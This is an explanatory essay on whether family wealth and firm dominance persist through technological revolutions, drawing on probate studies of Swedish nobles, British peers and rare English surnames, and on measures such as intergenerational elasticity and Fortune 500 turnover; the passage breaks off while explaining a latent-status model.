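# Do wealth and firm dominance persist through technological revolutions?

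## What it means for an advantage to persist, and how it is measured

Economists and historians have long asked how much of an advantage in wealth or market position lasts from one era to the next. The technological revolutions of steam, electricity and computing were hard tests of such advantages because each changed which goods were profitable to make and which assets were worth owning. Each also gave newcomers an opening against incumbents, the families and firms that already held leading positions when the technology arrived. Some incumbents kept their positions, but many lost them. The same question now applies to the companies and founders with an early lead in artificial intelligence.

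Persistence is how much of an earlier advantage remains at a later date. No single number captures it, because it depends on whose advantage one tracks and what one measures. Much of the disagreement about the historical record arises because authors track different things.

### Whose advantage, and on what scale

A family, its fortune and the firm that produced the fortune can quickly become separated. Heirs who sell the family business may stay rich for a century while the business fails under its new owners. In other cases, the firm prospers but the founder's grandchildren own none of it.

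A group's advantage can persist more strongly than the advantages of its individual members. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of the largest American manufacturing and mining companies. Firms founded between about 1880 and 1920 were the most common kind on the lists for 1917, 1955 and 2018, although most of the individual companies from that period did not stay on the lists. Solon's *What Do We Know So Far About Multigenerational Mobility?* cites American estimates of income persistence by the economist Tom Hertz. When Hertz compared families only with others of the same race, Black or white, a parent's income advantage of 10 per cent went with an advantage of 3 to 4 per cent for the child. Between the two groups, the corresponding figure was nearly 12 per cent, so the proportional gap between Black and white average incomes grew.

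Whether an advantage persists depends as much on the scale used to measure it as on the unit. Suppose a family has $10 million in a country whose households own $1 billion in all. It is the tenth-richest family and holds 1 per cent of the total. Forty years later, after allowing for inflation, the family has $20 million, but the country's wealth has grown to $4 billion, and most of the increase belongs to a large new middle class. Nobody has overtaken the family, so its advantage is unchanged when measured by rank, but it has doubled in absolute wealth and halved as a share of the total, to 0.5 per cent. This loss of share is called dilution. The old fortune becomes a smaller part of the whole, even while it grows, because new wealth appears in other hands.

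Firms, too, can grow while falling in rank. *The Churn Among Firms*, a Dallas Fed study, covers American companies ranked by stock-market value between 1990 and 1998. It reports that hundreds of new firms entered the rankings and passed established ones, yet an overwhelming majority of companies gained value, including many that fell in rank.

Concentration is the share of an industry or economy that the largest firms hold, whichever firms these are. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest businesses' share of American production rose persistently over a century. That share can rise even if all the top firms are replaced, so rising concentration is not evidence that any particular firm will stay dominant.

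### The intergenerational elasticity

For families, the standard measure is the intergenerational elasticity, written *b*. It is the percentage by which a child's expected wealth is higher when the parent's wealth is 1 per cent higher. Researchers estimate it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the two:

log(child's wealth) = *a* + *b* × log(parent's wealth) + *e*

Here *a* is the general growth of wealth between the generations, and *e* is the part of the child's wealth that the parent's wealth does not predict. Rich and poor parents have equally rich children on average if *b* is 0, while proportional gaps between families do not shrink if *b* is 1.

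Because the equation is in logarithms, a family with *R* times the average wealth can expect its children to have *R* to the power *b* times the average of their own generation. If the same relationship holds in each generation, the expected multiple after *n* generations is *R* to the power *b*ⁿ. The table shows the results for a family that starts with 16 times the average wealth, using a *b* of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.72. The second value is within the range that the economic historian Gregory Clark has estimated from rare English surnames.

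| Generations later | Multiple of average wealth, *b* = 0.5 | Multiple of average wealth, *b* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.7 |

After five generations, or about 150 years, the advantage has almost disappeared in one case but is still clear in the other. These are expected outcomes, and actual families vary widely around them. "Average" here means the geometric mean, which is well below the ordinary mean when a few people own a great deal.

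Multiplying *b* by itself to get from one generation to five assumes that *e* is unrelated to the grandparent's wealth, but the fitted line guarantees only that *e* is unrelated to the parent's. If *e* is related to the grandparent's wealth, the multiplication gives the wrong answer. Stuhler (2025), in *Multigenerational Inequality*, calls this mistake the "iterated regression fallacy".

Solon describes several ways this can happen. Suppose the true correlation between parent and child is 0.5 and halves with each further generation, but a fifth of the variation in the records is noise. The measured correlations are then 0.4 for parents, 0.2 for grandparents and 0.1 for great-grandparents. A researcher who squared the 0.4 to predict the correlation for grandparents would get 0.16, which is too low. Group differences have a larger effect. In another of Solon's examples, with invented numbers,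 the averages of social groups persist at 0.8 per generation and family differences within each group at only 0.3. The parent-child correlation is 0.5, as in the first column of the table, but the correlation across five generations is 0.13, whereas repeated multiplication gives 0.03. After five generations, the family that started at 16 times the average would expect to have about 1.4 times the average, rather than 1.09.

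A well-known model by Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes predicts that advantages fade faster than multiplying parent-child figures implies. In the model, parents invest in their children's skills and also pass on some of their own luck in talent and upbringing. A parent who earned little despite having rich parents probably had bad luck of this kind and passes some of it on. Most of the studies that Stuhler reviews instead find that advantages fade more slowly than parent-child figures suggest, although the difference shrinks considerably, and sometimes disappears, once researchers account for both parents. Extrapolating from a single pair of generations is therefore more likely to understate long-run persistence than to overstate it.

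Many wealth studies use ranks rather than logarithms. Ranks work even for people who own nothing or are in debt, whose wealth has no logarithm. A rank correlation compares a child's position within their generation with the parent's position in theirs. A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0 means the two positions are unrelated. Using Swedish records covering up to four generations, Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström (2018), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance*, found rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between parents and children and 0.1 to 0.2 between grandparents and grandchildren. Ranks ignore the distance between positions, whereas *b* rises if wealth gaps widen from one generation to the next, even if every family keeps its rank. A technological revolution may well widen those gaps, so the two measures can give different results for such a period.

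### Turnover on a list of leaders

Firms have no regular generations, so there is no equivalent of the parent-child equation for them. Researchers mostly compare lists of the largest firms at different dates. Turnover is the fraction of names on an earlier list, whether of firms or fortunes, that are missing from a later one. If 30 of the top 100 are still there after twenty years, turnover is 70 per cent.

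The first difficulty is defining "largest". Ranking by sales favours wholesalers, which sell large volumes at thin margins, while ranking by assets favours businesses with heavy plant. Stock-market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a young firm can rank high by this measure long before it does by sales. The historians Gospel and Fiedler rank by employment instead, and note that every measure has drawbacks. The choice often depends on which records exist. For 1917, the best American list uses assets because few companies then published their sales. Ma and colleagues avoid market value over long periods because the set of listed companies keeps changing. Ford was private until the 1950s, and the number of public companies in the United States fell by half between the 1990s and the 2010s. Some of the apparent turnover between two lists may come from a change in the measure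 used.

Measured persistence also depends on which companies a list includes. FEE, an American foundation that promotes free-market economics, counted 59 companies from the 1955 Fortune 500, the business magazine's ranking by sales, that were still in the Fortune 500 in 2017, or under 12 per cent. But the 1955 list included only manufacturing and mining companies, while the 2017 list also included banks, insurers and retailers, which left fewer places for the old industrial firms. Ma and colleagues compared the top 388 industrial companies from 1955 with the 388 industrial companies in Fortune's top 1,000 for 2018 and found that 21 per cent had survived, nearly twice FEE's figure.

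Even that survival rate depends on how one treats mergers. Another 21 per cent of the 1955 firms had passed to companies that were on the 2018 list, as Quaker Oats did when PepsiCo bought it. Counting these doubles survival to 42 per cent. Foreign companies, which the Fortune list excludes, had bought a further 22 per cent. Some of these sales were successes for the seller, while others were rescues, such as U.S. Steel's purchase of National Steel out of bankruptcy. A takeover at a good price ends the firm as a separate company but leaves its owners at least as rich as before, so high turnover among firms is weak evidence of turnover among fortunes.

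Annual turnover is no safer to extrapolate than *b*. *What Does Fortune 500 Turnover Mean?* (Stangler and Arbesman, 2012) reports that 29 companies, or about 6 per cent, left the list in the median year between 1955 and 1993. If every firm ran that risk each year and none came back, only about 2 per cent of the 1955 names would remain by 2018. The actual figure is far higher, partly because some firms return; 248 companies had entered and left twice, and one had done so 14 times. Much of the yearly turnover comes from firms near the bottom of the list moving on and off it.

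### Dating the revolutions

A general-purpose technology spreads to most industries and keeps improving. Economists commonly add that it makes further inventions easier. The usual examples are steam, electricity and computing. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have these traits to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from an ordinary one in how strongly it has them.

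Jovanovic and Rousseau start an era when the technology reaches 1 per cent of use in the median industry and end it when adoption levels off. They measure electricity by its share of factory horsepower, which puts the American era at 1894 to about 1930, the years that also brought mass production. They measure computers by the share of equipment and software in the capital stock. That era begins in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, and adoption was still rising when they wrote. They place the heyday of steam in America around 1870 and its end around 1899. Britain began to mechanise in the last decades of the eighteenth century, so the age of steam and factories there covers roughly 1780 to 1900.

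Other starting points are defensible. Thomas Edison's power station in New York opened in 1882, and large computers were in use in the early 1950s. Ma and colleagues date the fall in the cost of adopting modern large-scale production to 1860–1900, mostly before the electrical era begins under the Jovanovic–Rousseau rule. The choice affects who counts as an incumbent. General Electric, founded in 1892, was an established leader if electrification began in 1894 and a newcomer if it began in 1882. A study that uses a later start date will tend to find more successful incumbents, because it counts some of the revolution's early winners as incumbents.

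### Survivors and baselines

Studying only famous survivors overstates persistence because it leaves out the firms that declined or disappeared. *Marshall's 'trees' and the global 'forest'* (Hannah, 1997) follows all of the world's 100 largest industrial companies in 1912 through to 1995. Procter & Gamble was among a few whose descendants had reached eight or nine times their initial size, but the most common outcomes were disappearance and decline. Hannah argues elsewhere that researchers should fix the population of firms beforehand and follow every member forward.

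Family studies run the same risk, less visibly, because families die out, emigrate or change their names. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, linked taxpayers in Florence in 1427 to people with the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records, and found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04 across nearly six centuries. A ruined family that left the city would be missing from the 2011 records, so its fall would go uncounted. To check for this, they compared surnames with and without a match, and found roughly similar earnings and wealth in the two groups. The result also held when they corrected for the chance of a match, using features such as a surname's complexity. These checks are reassuring, but they can't show what happened to the families that vanished.

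The other mistake is to credit a revolution with the turnover seen during it, since leaders change in quiet decades too. In *Dynamics of ranking*, Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2021) studied 30 ranked lists, including universities, English words and the Fortune 500. They measured each list's flux, the probability that an item enters or leaves between one observation and the next, and found it steady over time. They then built a model that contained no information about technology or management. At each step, there is one probability that a randomly chosen item jumps to a random rank, shifting others up or down, and another that a randomly chosen item is replaced by a new one. With these two probabilities fitted to each list, the model reproduced the main patterns of movement in the real rankings, which suggests that chance alone can replace all the original names on a list.

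A claim like "half the leading firms disappeared during electrification" means little unless it is compared with the figure for an equally long period with no revolution, taken from a list with the same rules. Jovanovic and Rousseau make a comparison of this kind and find that firms entered and left the stock market at higher rates during the electrical and computer eras than in the decades between, and that new firms invested more relative to incumbents. This is better evidence than a raw count of firms that disappeared. However, joining the stock market is not the same as starting up, and a new listing need not displace another firm.

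An average can stay steady even when particular industries are in upheaval. *Steady change* (Louçã and Mendonça, 2002) examined the 200 largest American manufacturers across the twentieth century and found that turbulence came in bursts, each concentrated in specific industries, and that it increased over time. A list covering the whole economy can obscure such a burst.

A family's decline also has to be compared with a baseline. With *b* at 0.72, a family with 16 times average wealth should expect to fall to a little over 7 times the average in one generation, regardless of technological change. If a landed family's wealth fell by that much between 1840 and 1870, the decline was no larger than such a family could expect in any thirty years, so it is not evidence that railways and cotton mills were the cause.

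## Landed fortunes and new industrial fortunes, 1750 to the present

Landed nobles were among the richest people in Europe when Britain began to mechanise, and historians disagree about how long their dominance lasted. In *The Age of Revolution*, Eric Hobsbawm argued that the French and industrial revolutions gradually produced a bourgeois society, in which industrialists replaced the nobility as the leading class. Arno Mayer, in *The Persistence of the Old Regime* (1981), argued that aristocrats still dominated the politics, wealth and culture of western Europe until the First World War.

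For a long time neither side had consistent figures. Historians relied on family letters, estate ledgers and newspaper stories about struggling lords, sources that could support almost any account. More recent work uses probate records, which list what people owned at death, to compare whole groups over a century or more. The results from Sweden and Britain favour Mayer's view that aristocratic wealth survived, although the aristocracy's share of all wealth fell a great deal.

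### The Swedish nobility

Swedish records suit the question unusually well because the House of Nobility has listed every noble family since 1626, and from 1723 the law required an inventory of a dead person's property, including land and debts. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) compares more than 200 inventories of nobles for each of the years 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900 with about 4,000 inventories of commoners. Young adults are underrepresented among the dead, so the researchers weighted the inventories to describe the living adult population. The last column of the table uses their unweighted counts.

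| Year | Nobles' average wealth (average Swede = 1) | Nobles' share of private wealth | Nobles' share of population | Sampled nobles poorer than the average Swede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 59.6 | 29% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 1800 | 21.7 | 8% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 1850 | 29.4 | 10% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 1900 | 19.3 | 5% | 0.3% | 40% |

Bengtsson and colleagues distrust the wealth share for 1800, because that year's sample has unusually few counts and barons.

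The nobility's share of private wealth fell from 29 to 5 per cent partly because nobles became a smaller share of the population. The crown created few new noble families after the 1790s, while the number of commoners kept growing. A group's share of all wealth equals its share of the population multiplied by its relative average wealth. If nobles had still been 0.4 per cent of the population in 1900, at 19.3 times the average wealth, they would have held nearly 8 per cent of private wealth. The published figures are too rounded for an exact split, but the nobility's shrinking population share accounts for between a fifth and a little over a third of the proportional fall. The rest occurred because nobles' average wealth fell relative to that of the whole population.

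Most of that loss came before industry was important in Sweden, where factories spread mainly in the second half of the nineteenth century. By 1850 the nobles' average wealth had halved relative to the national mean, and more than a third of the nobles in the sample were poorer than the average Swede. The 1750 average is uncertain, however, because a few estates dominate it. Johan Sack, a baron who owned six landed estates, had 35 times the wealth of the average noble. If the sample of 209 people were unweighted, his wealth would be about a sixth of the total.

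Hobsbawm was right that the bourgeoisie as a whole came to own far more than the nobility. Its share of Swedish private wealth rose from 31 per cent in 1850 to 57 per cent in 1900. But the nobles' share fell by only 5 percentage points over those fifty years, while the peasant farmers' share fell by 21. In 1900 the average noble was still nearly four times as rich as the average member of the bourgeoisie.

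Wealth also became more unequal among nobles. The richest tenth held 70 per cent of the group's wealth in 1750 and 82 per cent in 1900, although the margins of error overlap. The 40 per cent of nobles who had less wealth than the Swedish average by 1900 were not necessarily poor by the standards of the time, because large fortunes pulled up the average. About 60 per cent of Swedes belonged to a working and lower-middle class whose wealth per person was only a fifth of the average.

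Counts and barons were about three times as rich as untitled nobles in 1750 and about five times as rich in 1900. Over the same period, the proportion of their wealth in rural property rose from 37 to 69 per cent. Untitled nobles moved out of land and into shares, bonds and loans, which made up 53 per cent of their wealth by 1900. Thure Freidenfelt, who came from an untitled family and died in Stockholm that year, left shares in six companies, including a railway and an ironworks, but no land. The richest noble in the 1900 sample, Baron Otto Ramel, had 87 per cent of his wealth in agriculture. He had inherited an entailed estate, which the law required each owner to pass on undivided. Ramels were also among the three richest nobles in the 1750 and 1800 samples.

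As a group, the nobility lost its lead in wealth much more slowly than rich families usually do. At an intergenerational elasticity of 0.72, a family with 60 times the average wealth would expect to have only about twice the average after five generations, but the nobility still had 19 times the average. This comparison overstates the nobles' success, because the elasticity describes typical families, while a few enormous estates pull up the figure of 19. The group also gained new members, as commoners who had married nobles rose from 12 per cent of the sample in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1900. Even so, old noble families owned 31 of Sweden's 50 largest holdings of arable land in the early 2000s, and noble surnames remain unusually common in elite professions.

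### Why industry could enrich landowners

Industrialisation raised the value of several assets landowners already had. Growing towns needed more food, and the price of Swedish farmland roughly quadrupled between 1850 and 1900 while consumer prices rose by less than a third. A family that simply kept its estate became much richer. Many estates also had sawmills, brick kilns or mines. Baron Adam Reuterswärd, the second-richest noble in the 1850 sample, had about 40 per cent of his wealth in an ironworks, and Axel Adelswärd, the third-richest in 1900, had a copper works on his entailed estate.

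Land under a growing city was better still. A landowner whose fields lay in the path of London's expansion could collect many times the old rent without building anything, and no foreign producer could ship in a substitute. Farm produce, however, could be imported. Steam power had helped to enrich the owners of farmland by creating industrial towns, but from the 1870s railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. English farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth. Swedish estates came through fairly well by switching to sugar beet, dairy and meat.

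Even landowners who gained in this way could see their share of total wealth shrink. Bengtsson and colleagues note that land in Belgium fell from 60 per cent of national wealth in 1846 to 20 per cent in 1913, yet the nobles remained part of the economic elite. Factories, railways and securities had added new wealth faster than land rose in value. French nobles also went through a political revolution, but most families kept the bulk of their property. Some who received compensation for confiscated land put the money into government bonds and lived on the interest. In Paris, the nobles' share of private wealth fell from 30 per cent in 1847 to 15 per cent in 1911.

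In Finland, by contrast, peasant farmers owned much of the forest. When sawmills and paper makers needed timber, many ordinary households gained, and wealth inequality fell as the country industrialised in the second half of the nineteenth century. Industrial demand favoured those who already owned the scarce resource, and in Sweden and Britain the owners were often noblemen.

### British peers since 1858

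The British evidence extends closer to the present but covers a narrower group. A hereditary peerage usually passes to the eldest son alone, whereas Swedish noble status generally passed to all the children. A study of peers therefore leaves out most younger sons and daughters, who inherited less, and should find fewer poor aristocrats than the Swedish study for that reason alone.

In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) searched the probate records of England and Wales for the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018, and found 3,074 of them. They converted each estate into 2018 pounds twice, once by adjusting for retail prices, to see whether peers became poorer in absolute terms, and once by holding constant the estate's size relative to GDP per head, to see whether they became poorer relative to the rest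 of the economy.

The standard histories tie the aristocracy's troubles to the agricultural depression that began in the 1870s. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the decline from the end of that decade. F. M. L. Thompson's *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963) reports that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply after 1878, sometimes by half. But it calls the years from 1880 to 1914 an "Indian summer" and puts the eclipse of landed society after 1914.

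Bond and Morton found that the value of peers' estates grew after inflation during the depression and kept pace with GDP per head, while farmland prices collapsed. The estates also did not rise with farmland prices when these increased at least sixfold between the 1930s and the 1970s. To date the decline in peers' wealth, Bond and Morton tested for the year in which the trend in average wealth changed. They found the break at 1868 when they arranged the peers by year of birth, at 1922 by the year they took their titles, and at 1935 by year of death. All three dates fit a generation that inherited soon after the First World War.

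Peers stayed rich even after that. In every decade the median peer left more than £1 million in 2018 prices, and in most years the average peer had several times the average wealth of the richest 1 per cent of the population. The main change was a fall in the share of the country's wealth held by the rich as a whole. *Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins, 2021) uses 18 million digitised English probates to show that the top 1 per cent's share fell from 73 per cent in 1892 to 20 per cent in 1992.

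Peers' wealth followed that decline closely, and on the whole they lost much of their share of wealth while keeping their rank among the rich. In Bond and Morton's statistical model, a 1 per cent fall in the average wealth of the richest 1 per cent went with a 0.9 per cent fall in peers' estates, after inflation. A 1 per cent fall in the top group's share of wealth went with a steeper fall, of about 1.7 per cent, in peers' estates relative to GDP per head. The steeper fall need not mean that peers were slipping behind other rich people, because Britain's total wealth also shrank relative to national income in the first half of the twentieth century.

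### Land and newcomers in the probate figures

The finding about farmland is weaker because the probate figures omit most of the land. Aristocratic families usually placed their main estates in a settlement, a legal arrangement that gave each heir the income for life but limited his power to sell. Settled land does not appear in the probate figures before 1926, and Bond and Morton excluded it after that date to keep the series consistent. When the price of this land fell, their figures did not directly include the loss.

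Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, gives an idea of how much wealth is missing. Among 12 gentry landowners who died between 1926 and 1935 and whose records list settled and unsettled property separately, 82 per cent of combined wealth was settled. If a peer in 1870 had the same proportion in settlement, and all the settled property was farmland, a two-thirds fall in land prices would have cut his total wealth by more than half without changing the unsettled part, which Bond and Morton measure. This is an extreme case, since many peers also owned minerals or urban land, and 12 estates are a very small sample.

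Bond and Morton argue that personal wealth still reflects the wider fortune, because the income from settled land went to the heir. If so, a long fall in rents should have reduced what peers saved, but the figures show no such reduction. They infer that peers had already moved a substantial part of their wealth out of farming by the 1870s. That is plausible, but the probate calendars give only a total for each person, not a list of assets, so the inference is indirect.

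Wealth could also move from the unmeasured part to the measured part without growing. In the Sutton family, Lincolnshire baronets who owned property in Mayfair, one holder of the estate left £45,000 in 1873, the next about £150,000 in 1891 and the third £1 million in 1918. The family seems to have sold little land between 1891 and 1918. Rothery thinks the third holder, who died on active service at 27, probably held the estate outside any settlement, so that old wealth appeared in the records for the first time. Land sales could have a similar effect. An Act of 1882 allowed the life tenant of a settled estate to sell it. By the usual estimate, which some historians question, about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921.

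In Rothery's main sample, 250 gentry landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935 left an average of about £78,000 in unsettled wealth. He found no sustained fall during the depression and a marked rise among those who died between 1910 and 1919, which he attributes partly to land sales. The Strode family of Devon, who had interests in mines and railways as well as farms, are an example. Their papers show that they put land with a reserve value of about £43,000 up for auction in the summer of 1919. Within months, George Strode asked his broker to invest £22,000, of which £15,000 went into Australian state bonds.

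Cannadine treats such a family as an example of decline because it gave up the land on which its local standing rested, while a study of personal wealth would count it as a survivor. Much of Cannadine's disagreement with Bond and Morton comes from this difference, and both sides can be right about the same family. Cannadine himself described families moving out of land and into business, and accepted that the richest fared well. Spear's, a wealth magazine, followed up 29 great landed families that Cannadine had singled out and found 22 still recognisably aristocratic, with a combined £16 billion and a million acres. The other seven had lost their titles or no longer had significant land.

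New peers also complicate the averages, because from the 1880s governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the older landed families. Bond and Morton's *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article on the same probate records, separates the two groups and concludes that the newcomers' estates masked a decline in peers' wealth between the wars. It dates the serious decline from the Second World War, later than the 2024 article does. The gap between old and new peerages closed over time, as the newer and richer families lost more. That counts against the idea that landed families lost their wealth because of an aristocratic distaste for commerce, since business dynasties with titles did no better at keeping theirs.

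Aristocrats also acquired new money through marriage. *Peers, Buccaneers and Downton Abbey* (2021) reports that when farm prices fell in the nineteenth century, landed families had less cash for dowries, and peers more often married foreign women and the daughters of British businessmen instead. In *Social capital and elite persistence in late Victorian and Edwardian England*, Noble (2024) linked records of 2.2 million wealth-holders to the genealogies of titled families. The wealth of titled families drifted back towards a higher average than that of other rich families. Noble also found that the aristocracy had long admitted new wealth in a controlled way, which partly explains how it persisted as a group.

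### Inheritance tax and hidden wealth

The break around 1920 coincides with a sharp increase in inheritance tax. The top rate was 8 per cent when the modern tax began in 1894 and 20 per cent by 1910. It doubled to 40 per cent in 1920 and reached 80 per cent by 1950, before falling back to 40 per cent in the 1980s. Bond and Morton found that peers who took their titles from 1920 onwards left estates nearly £10 million smaller on average, in 2018 prices.

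A high tax could have this effect by shrinking the inheritance a peer received, or by encouraging him to give his wealth away, put it in trust or save less before he died. To separate the two, Bond and Morton included both the tax rate when each peer took his title and the rate when he died. Initially, high rates at either date went with smaller inflation-adjusted estates. Once they also accounted for the fortunes of the rich in general, the rate at inheritance no longer mattered, but the rate at death still did in most versions of the model. They conclude that peers differed from other rich people mainly in their efforts to avoid the tax, and they attribute those efforts to a desire to keep a dynasty's wealth together.

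The result shows only that inheritance tax hit peers no harder than it hit other wealthy families. It does not show that the tax did little harm to inherited fortunes, because the tax was one of the reasons the rich in general lost ground, and a model that removes the general decline also removes much of the tax's effect. The model also cannot separate peers who hid their money from those who spent it.

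Other evidence confirms that avoidance was common. Neil Cummins compared what rich English families declared at death before and after 1920. The socialist newspaper Morning Star reported in *England's elite hiding billions of inherited wealth* that he identified more than 9,000 dynasties with £9 billion missing, and estimated that elite families had concealed at least 35 per cent of their inheritance. He also estimated that hidden wealth explains between 20 and 32 per cent of the recorded decline in the wealth of the richest up to 1992. Most of the decline was therefore real, but a study that takes probate records at face value will understate how much wealth rich families kept.

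Industrial families used the same methods. *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich* (Scott, 2021) describes how Sir John Ellerman, a shipping magnate and the richest man in Britain, transferred very large investments to a company in Prince Edward Island, Canada, shortly before his death in 1933. Tax officials believed that his family owned the company. Another shipowner, Sir Robert Houston, moved to Jersey with all his property and so avoided British probate.

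The First World War did more damage to large British fortunes than the tax rates alone would indicate. Scott cites an estimate by Cummins that the war destroyed 57 per cent of the wealth of Britain's economic elite. The great losses of the British rich began with that war and the taxes that followed it, more than a century after the first cotton mills. Forecasts about large fortunes therefore depend heavily on assumptions about future taxes on capital.

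### Who made the new fortunes

New people became rich even as old wealth survived. In *The First Industrialists* (1985), François Crouzet traced the origins of men who founded large industrial businesses in Britain between 1750 and 1850. Most came from middle-ranking families of merchants, small manufacturers, shopkeepers and farmers, and few were the sons of great landowners or labourers. Founding an industrial business was therefore far more often a route from comfort to great wealth than a route out of poverty. Aristocrats gained from the industrial revolution mainly by owning land and minerals rather than by building and running factories.

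Their heirs had a reputation for wasting what the founders had built, as in the Lancashire saying "clogs to clogs in three generations". Tom Nicholas tested this idea in a 1999 article named after the saying, and found that British entrepreneurs who had inherited a business added to their wealth more slowly over their lifetimes than those who had founded one. However, an heir who added little to a large fortune could still die very rich.

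Historians also disagree about how often founders and their heirs put business fortunes into land. Lawrence Stone and William Rubinstein argued that few businessmen bought large estates, so the landed elite was less open than people had believed. Thompson objected that they had counted only big estates and missed the many buyers of 1,000 to 3,000 acres. Rothery's figures support Thompson. In Hertfordshire, close to London, the smaller landowners left much more personal wealth than the larger ones. Many gentry families there had bought their estates from the late eighteenth century onwards with money from banking, finance and the professions. Some of the landed wealth of 1900 therefore came from commercial fortunes.

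Rubinstein used the probates of millionaires to argue that commerce and finance produced more great British fortunes than manufacturing, and that London was the centre of wealth-making. *Occupational Wealth Estimates from Probate Data, 1858-1908* (Noble and Mauri, 2021) supports him on London. It maps estates of more than £10,000 between 1861 and 1881 and finds them concentrated in and around the capital, with the cotton county of Lancashire as a notable exception. However, where a rich person died is only a rough guide to where the money came from, since a northern manufacturer could retire to the south.

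Probate records show a fortune only after its owner dies, so Scott studied people who were still alive. His main source is the tax authorities' confidential list of the 438 people who declared incomes above £50,000 for 1928/9, which officials treated as the income from £1 million of capital. The list omits many names, so he used tax appeals, probates and other records to identify 319 people with such incomes, and he could assign 297 to a sector. Only 9.4 per cent were landowners, compared with 15.9 per cent of the millionaires in Rubinstein's probates for 1920–39. Scott suggests that probate exaggerates the importance of land because a landed estate appears in the records every generation, whereas a businessman may not appear until decades after making his first million.

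Businessmen had also overtaken the greatest landowners at the top of the list. Rubinstein had argued that the greatest landowners were richer than any businessman until 1914 or later. By 1928 the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster had fallen to seventh and eighth, with taxable incomes of £360,000 and £336,000. Ellerman, whose father was an immigrant corn broker and left £600, ranked first with £1,553,000. James Williamson, a pioneer of the mass production of linoleum, ranked second with £760,000. The surviving landed millionaires still had incomes almost 50 per cent above the millionaire average.

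Relatively few of the new fortunes came from the most technically advanced industries. Tobacco, shipbuilding, shipping, brewing, distilling, food, merchant banking and a group of smaller textile industries had 42 per cent of the non-landed millionaires but earned only 15.5 per cent of the country's profits. Chemicals had fewer millionaires than its profits would predict. Scott argues that the first group produced so many millionaires because its firms could limit competition. Shipping lines, for example, divided routes among themselves, and brewers owned the pubs that sold their beer at a time when licensing laws made new pubs hard to open. Rayon was an exception among the technically advanced industries. Courtaulds, which produced five of the millionaires, had a new technology and a patent that kept rivals out.

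Family ownership may partly explain the same pattern, because an industry's profits create more millionaires when they go to a few large owners than when they are spread among thousands of small shareholders. In firms that had more than one millionaire, Scott found 63 millionaires who took an active part in the business. Fifty of them belonged to the founding family or to the family of a firm it had merged with.

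## Families traced by surname and family tree, 1600 to 2022

Peers and Swedish nobles are easy to follow because their titles are on record, but most rich families have no title. Economic historians have therefore turned to surnames and genealogies, which also cover families that have lost their money. Gregory Clark, who has led much of the English work, concludes that English families lose an advantage in social status as slowly today as they did before the industrial revolution. Many of his critics accept that advantages last longer than parent-child comparisons suggest, but they dispute what he has measured and whether it has stayed constant.

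### How a rare surname stands in for a family

*Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2015) follows 18,869 people with rare surnames across five generations. Only a few dozen people had a name such as Angerstein or Bazalgette, and many of them were relatives, so a researcher can treat everyone with that name as one large family without knowing who was whose child. This would not work for a common name such as Smith, because most Smiths are unrelated.

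Clark and Cummins describe their procedure in an earlier draft, which has a slightly larger sample of 21,618. They chose 634 surnames that no more than 40 people each had at the 1881 census. They identified rich families mainly from the names of people who had left at least £100,000 between 1809 and 1839, and poor families from lists of paupers and of people charged with crimes. They collected the adult deaths under those names from 1858 to 2012 and looked up the probate value of each estate. If an estate was too small to need probate, they generally assumed it was worth half the legal minimum.

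Clark and Cummins grouped the surnames by the average wealth of people who died between 1858 and 1887, and kept the same groups for every later generation. They used people called Brown, a common name of middling status, to represent the national average. The table shows their logarithms converted into multiples of that average, so the figures are based on geometric means.

| Average year of birth | Rich surnames' wealth (average = 1) | Prosperous surnames' wealth (average = 1) | Rich-surname adults with probate | All adults with probate |
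|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 187 | 21 | 83% | 15% |
| 1843 | 27 | 12 | 66% | 22% |
| 1872 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 73% | 40% |
| 1902 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 68% | 46% |
| 1925 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 61% | 43% |

Clark and Cummins calculated a group's elasticity by dividing the logarithm of its multiple in one generation by the logarithm of its multiple in the generation before. The elasticity for the rich and prosperous surnames together averaged 0.74 over the four steps, and the published article puts the underlying elasticity at 0.70 to 0.75 throughout the period. Because the surnames were rare, they could also identify the fathers of about a fifth of the sample. The elasticity between these fathers and their own children was only 0.43, or 0.50 excluding fathers whose wealth they had to assume.

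Neither figure fell as taxes rose. The top rate of inheritance tax was about 4 per cent for people who died before 1888 and averaged 69 per cent for those who died between 1960 and 1993, but the heirs of the heavily taxed generation fell towards average wealth no faster than earlier heirs. Hidden wealth is unlikely to explain this, because concealing money makes families look poorer in the probate records, which would make their decline appear faster.

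### Why surname averages give a higher figure

Clark and Cummins explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.74 with a model of latent status, a family's assumed underlying social standing, of which wealth, schooling and occupation are each imperfect signs. The model has two equations:

*w* = *x* + *e*

*x* (child) = *b* × *x* (parent) + *u*

Here *w* is the logarithm of a person's wealth relative to the average, *x* is latent status, and *e* is whatever makes someone richer or poorer than their status would suggest. Children inherit a fraction *b* of their parent's latent status and none of the parent's *e*. The part of their status that does not come from the parent is *u*.

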